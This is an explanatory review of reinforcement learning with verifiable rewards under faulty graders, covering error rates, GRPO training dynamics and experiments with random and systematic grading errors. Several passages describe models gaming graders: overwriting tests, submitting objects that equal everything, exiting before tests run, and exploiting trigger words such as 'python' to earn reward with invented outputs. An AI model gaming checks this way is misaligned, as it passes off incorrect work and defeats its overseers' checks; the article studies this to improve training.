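# Verifiable-reward training with unreliable graders, and rewards for calibrated honesty without ground truth

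## Verifiable rewards and the ways a grader can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or verifiable-reward training, trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem or writes code, a program or a second model checks the attempt, and the result becomes the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, traces the term to the training recipe for the open model Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

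Verifiable rewards are appealing because checking costs little and needs no human labels. But the checker is software with faults of its own, and training rewards whatever it accepts. A model may therefore be able to game it, although many researchers have assumed otherwise. The problem is harder when the aim is a model that states accurately how sure it is or reports honestly on its own work, because the fact needed to determine the reward may become available only months later or never.

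### One question, step by step

The policy is the model being trained. The grader, which papers often call the "verifier", is whatever assigns the reward. Suppose a question asks for the probability that the sum of two fair dice is divisible by three. The answer key, the reference that the grader compares answers with, contains 1/3. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, then goes through four steps.

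1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The grader finds the final answer in each and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0. Suppose four of the eight are right.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every right answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1.
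4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.

An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. In a group of eight, a right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only right one, and about 0.4 if only one other answer is wrong. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, whether the answers are all right or the grader has wrongly accepted them all.

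Suppose one of the four right answers is written as 12/36, the result of counting the 36 outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction as an example of a correct answer that a brittle rule may reject when the key is 1/3. If the grader rejects it, only three answers in the group get a reward of 1. The formula then gives those three about +1.29 and gives the 12/36 answer −0.77, the same as the wrong answers. The update therefore makes a piece of correct reasoning less likely, because the formula depends only on the reward and not on whether the answer is correct.

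### What graders check, and where errors get in

For maths, the usual grader is an answer-matching rule, which extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and checks whether it equals the key. These rules vary considerably in sophistication. Of the three that Huang, Zeng and colleagues studied in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one mostly compares characters, while the other two parse the formulas. For code, the grader is normally a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean verifies each line. Where answers are too varied for any rule, developers use a judge model, which is a language model that grades the answer, often with the key to compare it against.

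Each of these depends on the ground truth, the fact that a perfect grader would reward, and someone has to choose what that is. Rewarding a lucky guess is a grading error if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct final number.

Gupta and Joshi locate four places where errors enter.

The answer key can be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, gives an example from an extended test suite for short Python exercises. One exercise is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its running maximum when it should keep the larger value, so 48 of the 102 tests have the wrong expected output. For the string "Aaa", the expected output is 0, but the correct output is 1.

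A rule-based grader can fail at extraction, because it has to find the final answer in a page of working and normalise it before comparing it with the reference answer. Small differences in settings can have a large effect. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which Xin ran four configurations of popular maths checkers on the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%.

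A check can be too strict or too loose. Huang and colleagues show a rule that rejects 45° when the key is π/4. Xin found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Rajan repeatedly attacked SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and on 28.5% of the sampled tasks found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be incorrect. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 defects, including statements that are trivially true and statements that cannot be proved.

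Finally, the policy may have access to the grader. A coding model that can write files can overwrite the tests. Even without write access, a submitted program can define an object that compares as equal to everything, or exit before the tests run. Zhang lists both among the tricks that researchers have planted in test environments.

### Two error rates and one index

Two numbers summarise how often a grader errs. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

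J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that does no better than chance. When J is negative, wrong answers earn the reward more often than right ones.

One imaginary grader will serve as the example throughout. It accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so FPR = 0.1, FNR = 0.2 and J = 0.7. A right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, and the gap between them is J. The sign of that gap bears on whether errors merely slow learning or reverse it, which is the question that Rad, Filom and colleagues take up in *Rate or Fate?*

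These rates are easy to confuse with similar-sounding ones such as precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, and give the example grader 1,000 answers. With p = 0.5, it accepts 400 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 89%. With p = 0.1, it accepts 80 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong answers even though FPR and FNR are unchanged. Precision depends on how good the policy is as well as on the grader, which matters when reading published audits.

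### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

FPR and FNR don't specify which answers the grader gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. The example grader would err at random if it accepted every wrong answer with the same 10% probability. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or the answer. For example, one grader built for the paper rejects correct answers whenever the working contains the marker that opens a displayed formula.

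Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, another grader from Egashira and colleagues accepts any output that contains the word "Certainly", and a language model can begin any answer that way. Frequency matters because GRPO reinforces only what the policy samples, so a trigger that the policy never writes is never rewarded, even if the grader would reliably accept it.

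FPR and FNR stay fixed through training if the grader's errors are random, but they can drift if the errors are systematic, because the policy's answers change. For example, a grader that wrongly accepts only the incorrect answers that open with "Certainly" has an FPR of 0.1 when a tenth of incorrect answers open that way, and an FPR of 1 once they all do. An audit at the start of training could not distinguish this grader from one that errs at random, yet this kind of error can make a training run collapse.

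### How often real graders err

The table lists the figures that Gupta and Joshi emphasize most in their survey, with the studies they come from. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, or 1 − FNR.

| Grader and material | Measured errors | Original study |
|---|---|---|
| Three rule checkers, four maths datasets | Precision at least 0.99; average recall 0.86 to 0.93 | Huang and colleagues |
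| The same checkers, general science | Precision at least 0.98; recall 0.35 to 0.58 | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule checker, MATH-500 (competition maths) | No false positives; 10.4% false negatives | Cai and colleagues |
| Model grader, MATH-500 | 33.6% false positives; 16.2% false negatives | Cai and colleagues |
| Original tests of MBPP (short Python exercises) | 15.3% of samples pass although extended tests reject them | Zhang |

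The figures do not all measure the same thing, and the original studies show how far one can lean on each.

Huang and colleagues took answers from a strong open reasoning model and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each one matched the key. Two human annotators checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them. "Correct" here therefore means "agrees with the key", and the study would not detect errors in the key itself. A checker with a precision of 0.99 can also have an FPR well above 1%. If 80 of every 100 answers were right, a checker with that precision and a recall of 0.93 would accept nearly 4% of the wrong ones. The recall figures are averages across four datasets, and the simplest checker's recall fell to 0.78 on the hardest one.

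Gupta and Joshi report the MATH-500 percentages, which Cai and colleagues measured. Read as FPR and FNR, they give a J of about 0.90 for the rule checker and about 0.50 for the model grader, compared with 0.7 for the example grader. Model graders don't always accept this many wrong answers. One reward model in the survey accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones. Stronger judges also do better. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the true labels on 95.24% of 168 answers selected for a test of graders. However, agreement doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and 168 answers is a small sample.

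The MBPP figure needs the most care because it may not be an FPR. The original suite has about three tests per exercise, and the extended suite has about 105. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from a small coding model before any reinforcement learning and ran them against both suites. Gupta and Joshi's wording suggests that 15.3% of the programs that fail the extended tests pass the original ones, which would make the figure an FPR. But Zhang defines an exercise's leakiness as, among programs that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extended ones. On that definition, 15.3% is one minus the precision, and the FPR could be quite different.

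A program can fail the extended tests and still be correct. In a separate audit, Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the extended ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Zhang attributed the other failures to faulty extended tests, inputs that the exercise rules out, conventions that it never states, and time limits. The share judged wrong was 69% under the first set of audit rules and fell each time the rules accepted more excuses for failure. Because the rules could only lower this share, they guard against overestimating it but not against underestimating it. The shares for two other model families were 45% and 63%, so "about half" is a fair but rough summary.

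*TinyV*, a study of false negatives in the maths dataset Big-Math, makes a similar denominator error in a much-quoted figure. Its abstract puts false negatives at over 38% of model-generated responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the base was 226,000 responses that the checker had *rejected*, of which 38.5% were correct. The figure is therefore the share of rejections that were mistakes, not an FNR. If 90% of answers were right, two thirds of the example grader's rejections would be mistakes, but its FNR would still be 20%.

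Almost all of these audits use a fixed set of answers, but the policy being graded keeps changing during training. Huang and colleagues found that a rule checker has lower recall on answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions and write their results in less predictable forms. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the policy it is grading, and a measured rate can go out of date within a single training run.

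### Four situations

Each audit above checked a grader against a better one: GPT-4o with human spot checks, a hundred extra tests, or a person reading code. Whether a better grader exists depends on the task.

- The truth is checked perfectly. Simple arithmetic comes close, as does a formal proof of a statement that everyone agrees is the right one. J is 1, and the reward is the truth.
- The truth is checked with error. Most verifiable-reward training is of this sort. Somebody can regrade a sample with care and estimate FPR and FNR, provided they keep doing it as the policy changes.
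- The truth is known only later. A forecast of next year's inflation has a definite right answer, but no grader can have it on the day the model makes the forecast.
- The truth is not checkable. A model's account of why it gave an answer may be accurate or not, and often nobody has a way to find out. There is then no sample to regrade, so FPR and FNR have no values that anyone could measure.

The differences matter more when the model attaches a confidence c to its answer. A reward for calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, needs an outcome to compare with c. With an imperfect grader that outcome is noisy, and with a forecast it arrives after a delay. An uncheckable claim has no outcome available, so any reward for honesty about it must be based on something other than whether the claim is true.

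## Random grader errors and the speed of learning

If a grader errs at random and J is above zero, right answers still earn the reward more often than wrong ones, so the errors should slow training without changing its end result. This holds in an idealised model of GRPO. But real training runs stop early, and in experiments random errors have lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points.

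### How errors shrink the signal

Take one question, which the policy answers correctly with probability p. One formula gives the average reward for right and wrong answers alike:

expected reward = FPR + J × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Every answer gets the FPR term, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Only the gap of J remains.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of answers that earn a reward is q = FPR + J × p, and each reward is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is therefore J/σ.

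For the example grader at p = 0.3, q is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31, σ is about 0.46, and the gap is about 1.51. A perfect grader at the same p gives a gap of 2.18, so the errors leave about 69% of the signal. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the expected update shrinks by the same ratio. They also analyse Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, the errors multiply the expected update by exactly J, whatever the value of p.

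### From the gap to an equation of motion

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how accuracy changes during training. They track the share of wrong answers. Rewritten for p, the share of right ones, their equation is

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The squares come from two separate steps. Suppose a single number z, the log-odds of a right answer, controls the policy's behaviour on this question. The average push on z is the gap times p(1 − p), because GRPO can only compare right answers with wrong ones if both turn up. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which supplies the other factor.

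Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J > 0, p rises towards 1.
- If J = 0, p has no systematic tendency to move, though chance can still shift it.
- If J < 0, p falls towards 0, and more training makes the policy worse.

In the equation, p also stays at 0 if it starts there, because GRPO reinforces only what the policy samples. Progress is fastest on questions of medium difficulty.

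Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a grader at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This estimate leaves out σ, which matters a lot near the end of training. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so the few remaining wrong answers get very large negative advantages. With the example grader, σ levels off at 0.4 because the grader keeps rejecting a fifth of the right answers. This difference appears in the paper's own analysis of late training, where the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t² if FNR is zero, but only to 1/t if it isn't.

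The delay therefore depends on the target accuracy. According to the equation, training from p = 0.3 with the example grader takes about 1.6 times as long as with a perfect one to reach 90% accuracy, about 3 times as long to reach 99%, and about 9 times as long to reach 99.9%.

### False positives against false negatives

The two kinds of error affect J equally but σ differently. The table gives the gap for four graders, three of which have J = 0.7.

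| p | Perfect grader | Example grader (FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2) | False positives only (FPR 0.3) | False negatives only (FNR 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.18 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.41 |

σ is largest, and the gap smallest, when about half of the answers earn a reward. On a hard question false positives push the reward rate up towards one half, while false negatives push it further down. On an easy question it is the other way round. At equal J, then, false positives should do more damage while the policy is usually wrong, and false negatives should do more once it is usually right. The two cross at p = 0.5.

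Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, using a group size of eight. During training, they randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts. Each figure averages five runs on 594 validation problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
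|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives also do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their result about late training, but in that result the error falls faster when FNR is zero, which would make false negatives the more harmful of the two.

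The policy's accuracy explains the finding better. At p = 0.128, J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. This overstates the difference, because the formula assumes a large group. With groups of eight, a grader that rejects 70% of right answers would give no reward to about 73% of groups at this accuracy, so those groups would produce no update. Averaging over every possible group of eight brings the two values to about 0.75 and 0.60, which is closer to the modest difference in the results. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a calculation from the average accuracy is only a rough guide.

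*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) found the opposite asymmetry, with false negatives lowering accuracy faster than false positives. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Small models can get most of GSM8K right after training (the two that El Mansouri and colleagues trained with clean rewards reached 66% and 74%), whereas the policy in the coding experiment never solved much more than a fifth of its problems. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by holding J fixed and varying only the difficulty of the questions, so "false positives are worse" is not a safe general rule for random errors.

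### Errors that hit a whole group

The grader errors discussed so far occur independently for each answer. Two of the most optimistic results on noise come from a different design, which reverses the rewards for all answers to a question together.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. When the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training collapsed when the rewards for 50% of questions were reversed.

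Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test with GRPO on the short Python exercises of MBPP. Their reward is the share of three unit tests that a program passes. Reversing whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by less than 1 point at every rate they tried up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%. But the validation set has only 90 problems and the intervals are wide. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

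Plesner and colleagues derive why whole-group errors are mild. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability e, the average update is (1 − 2e) times the clean one, and 1 − 2e is J for such a grader.

They extend this to unequal error rates by having the grader make one decision for all the right answers in a group and another for all the wrong ones. With the example grader's rates, 72% of groups would keep their advantages, 2% would have them reversed, and 26% would produce no update because every answer would get the same reward. The average is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, which again equals J.

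If all eight answers in a group are right, a whole-group reversal does no harm, because every answer gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the question. But if each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 57% of such groups will contain at least one rejected answer. A lone rejected answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, and the other seven get about +0.4 each. Over many groups these effects average out between equally correct answers, but each one adds noise to an update that should have been zero.

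Plesner and colleagues found that 10% noise on single programs or single test results lowered the best score during training by 3.0 to 4.6 points across Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Whole-group noise at the same rate lowered it by at most about 1 point. These results contradict the reasoning of Lv and colleagues, who expected errors on single answers to slow convergence but have little effect on final performance. The noisier conditions had one or two runs per setting, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

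It is also unclear what the policies in these experiments were learning. Lv and colleagues ran another version in which the reward ignored the answer and only counted stock reasoning phrases such as "we know that". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before the outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit. That peak is within 5.6 points of the result with a perfect grader and 1.8 points below the 72.02% reached with 40% noise. The 72.02% is therefore much weaker evidence of noise tolerance than it looks.

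The MBPP experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Plesner and colleagues penalized answers with no properly marked code block and never corrupted this penalty. Their policies could therefore learn the format from a clean signal at any noise level, and the records don't fully separate gains in format from gains in coding.

### When slower learning means a worse model

A training run has a limited budget, so slower learning alone is enough to produce a worse model. In the equation of motion, by the time a perfect grader has taken the policy from 30% to 90% accuracy, the example grader has taken it to 80%. Both policies would approach the same accuracy with more training, but a developer who uses the example grader and stops at that point gets a model that is 10 percentage points less accurate. Rad and colleagues' coding runs lasted two passes through the data, and they explicitly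 take no position on where the curves would end.

Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the starting model. This changes the end point itself. Rad and colleagues add a term to their equation that pulls p back towards its starting value p₀, with strength β. Training settles where the two forces balance:

log-odds(p) − log-odds(p₀) = (η/β) × (J/σ) × p(1 − p)

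When the reward signal is weaker, the same pull from the penalty holds the policy at a lower accuracy. With p₀ = 0.3 and η/β = 10, the policy settles at about 90% with a perfect grader and about 81% with the example grader, and more training steps don't raise either figure. Using a model that solves each round of training exactly, El Mansouri and colleagues also find that whenever J is positive, the policy ends up better than it started but strictly worse than with clean rewards. The gap shrinks as the penalty weakens, so a very light penalty would not explain a large drop in accuracy.

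El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the losses. They randomly flipped the grader's verdicts on individual answers, trained five small models with Dr. GRPO and checked final accuracy against the true answers. One of their settings matches the example grader exactly.

| Model and task | Clean rewards | FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 (J = 0.7) | FPR 0.3, FNR 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
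| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The loss ranges from 1.8 to 12.8 points at the example grader's error rates, and from 0.2 to 30.7 points across all the settings tested, with the largest loss at J = 0.1. J alone does not predict the damage, since models trained under the same noise lost such different amounts. Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise than with less, probably because of chance variation between runs.

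The training set-up may account for part of these losses. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty but no clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the probability of the policy's outputs. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Noisy rewards produce more updates in wrong directions, so it makes sense that limiting each update would help.

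*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that sampling more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training, and that the returns to extra compute diminished sharply. If noise only slowed learning, the extra compute should have closed the gap.

This is evidence against using larger groups to make up for a poor grader, and it contradicts Rad and colleagues' suggestion that more samples per question would speed progress towards the same end point. It is less decisive against the equation of motion, which does not include group size. A larger group makes each update less erratic, but once the group is reasonably large, adding more samples hardly changes the average update. "Rate, not fate" most directly concerns running for more steps, which is a different way of using compute.

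In one experiment, random errors did more than slow learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. A weak start could matter in a way the equation leaves out, because it describes only the average update and not the random variation that comes from sampling a few answers. At p = 0.05, the factor p²(1 − p)² is about 28 times smaller than at p = 0.5, while the random variation shrinks much less. A policy that is rarely right may therefore get worse through random drift before the signal can improve it. This would explain why noise that is harmless to one model can make another collapse, but it is a conjecture, and the experiment used PPO, which the equation doesn't model.

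### Can a random reward teach anything?

At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and the equation of motion predicts no systematic improvement. Yet Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards. This result raises the question of how much graders matter, and researchers have offered three explanations for it.

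Shao and colleagues propose that training amplified useful habits the model already had, and that clipping caused this. Suppose an update may raise a word's probability by at most a fifth. A word with probability 0.1 hits the limit at 0.12, while a word with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and on balance they favour whatever the model was already likely to write. If its most likely approach is also a good one, accuracy rises. The phrase-counting experiment by Lv and colleagues supports the claim about habits, since it also produced a large gain in a Qwen model without checking any answers.

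Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's original training data probably included the test problems. If so, a random reward may only help the model recall answers it has already seen. The paper notes that gains from noisy and random rewards don't carry over to the Llama and OLMo model families. This fits the habits explanation as well as it fits contamination, because other families may have worse habits. Testing on problems the model hasn't seen would help distinguish the two explanations, since the gain should disappear if it came from recall but persist if it came from better working.

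*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) emphasizes entropy, the amount of randomness in the model's output. It argues that clipping under random rewards makes the model more deterministic, so it gives its most likely answer more often. This helps a model whose most likely answer is usually right, whether or not it has seen the test, and hurts one whose most likely answer is usually wrong.

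These mechanisms could operate together, and none of them involves the policy learning from the reward which answers are correct. They make experiments on noisy maths rewards with Qwen2.5 hard to interpret, because much of the improvement might have happened with any reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the claims of robustness in another way. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang built a set of wrong labels from a model's own mistakes, 16.4% of the labels were correct, because the original answer keys were incomplete or the matching rule had failed. A supposedly all-wrong dataset can therefore contain many correct labels. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, and with only wrong labels it fell by 9.0 points on MATH-500. But fixed wrong labels are systematic errors, so this result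 doesn't settle how much random noise reduces accuracy.

A run at J = 0 is a useful control for any study of noise tolerance because it measures how much a policy improves when the reward contains no information about correctness. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, the gain at J = 0 was 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards, so most of the improvement there depended on the grader.

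## Systematic grader errors that a model can learn to exploit

Unlike random errors, systematic errors give the policy a pattern to learn. If a grader accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, GRPO will reinforce that word and whatever else tends to appear with it. Some systematic errors do hardly any damage, but others can stall training or even destroy the skill it was supposed to build. The grader's initial error rates are a poor predictor of this harm.

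### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues added errors of a known form to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a library that can generate unlimited practice problems. Because a computer can always work out the true answer, the researchers could track, in every run, both the reward the faulty grader gave and the reward a perfect grader would have given.

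They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four answers to each. They sorted the results into three kinds of failure:

- **Delay**: true accuracy lags behind a run with a perfect grader but ends at a similar level.
- **Plateau**: true accuracy rises, then levels off well below the clean run.
- **Collapse**: true accuracy falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

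The table shows how often a single answer was right on 500 fresh questions.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that display a formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
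| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" understates one of these results, since OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random. The overall gains also overstate how much arithmetic the models learned. Sampling with less randomness raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Measured from 53.3%, the clean run gained 32 points and the "Certainly" run gained 11. The ordering is still solid, since it held across three random seeds and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern in shorter runs.

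The plateaus came from groups in which every answer earned the reward. With the grader that accepts near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. From then on, nearly every advantage was zero, and the policy stopped improving while many of its answers were still wrong.

The two keywords led to such different results because the models wrote different kinds of answers around them. In the "Certainly" run, the policy opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. In the "python" run, it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such output was −33.0534, when the correct result is 79.637. GRPO makes whole answers more likely, so it reinforced the invented output along with the keyword.

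### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity that they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all sampled answers y that contain t

where A*(y) is the advantage that y would get from a perfect grader. Take a group of four right answers (advantage +1) and four wrong ones (−1). If a phrase appears in three right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the figure is −0.5. A positive value means that the phrase usually accompanies good work.

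To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They chose 51 phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative, and trained a separate model for each. The grader for each model accepted any answer containing its phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

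| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau whether they were common or rare. As the policy learned to answer correctly, it also used the phrase more, until the grader accepted everything and the signal vanished. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, so correct answers spread faster than answers containing the phrase, the phrase died out, and accuracy came close to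 that of a clean run.

The initial FPR would not have predicted any of this. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so both graders began by accepting between a tenth and a sixth of wrong answers and rejecting no right ones. Both started with a J of about 0.85 or more, better than the example grader's 0.7. Random errors at that level would only have slowed learning, but J falls to 0 as a trigger spreads to every answer.

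The four runs above don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product is more negative for "let me verify" than for either positive phrase, yet the "let me verify" run ended with the highest accuracy. Treating the two quantities as separate conditions describes the results better.

Two further experiments show that a grader's error rate is a poor guide to training results. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepts near misses so that it accepted them only above the true value or only below it. This grader makes fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, yet training with it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it rewards a model for consistently erring in one direction.

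When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, learning was very slow but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it at all. This makes sense because a right answer always earned the reward. Using a trigger that always works earns just as much, so the policy has no reason to prefer being right, but using an unreliable trigger earns less on average.

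The same error can also ruin one policy without harming another. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that destroyed the base models had no effect on it. With the near-miss grader, the base models only plateaued, but this model collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01% of the true value.

Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for forecasting one, because computing it requires a perfect grader, or at least a carefully graded sample, and knowledge of which trigger to look for. The phrase experiment also covers only one model and one task, and a time limit cut 18 of the 51 runs short.

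### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general account of when exploitation grows. They assume that the grader accepts every right answer, so that false positives are its only errors. Let a be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of right answers is then

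p = a × (1 − h)

The average reward is simply a, and h doesn't affect it. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of answers at first and a fifth of those are wrong, so p is 40%. Later it accepts 80%, but three fifths are wrong. The reward has risen by 30 points while p has fallen to 32%. In general, correctness falls during training whenever

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

The left side is what the policy loses as accepted answers shift from right to wrong, and the right side is what it gains from having more answers accepted.

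Whether h grows depends on how the different kinds of answer are connected inside the model. Let s_R, s_W and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the model's weights most increases the log-probability of right answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. Then h grows if and only if

(s_W − s_R) · (s_R − s_N) + h × |s_W − s_R|² > 0

The first term, which the paper calls leakage, is positive when a change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over right ones. It can also be negative, which protects the policy. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative and increases with h. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself, because wrong answers contribute more to each update as they make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

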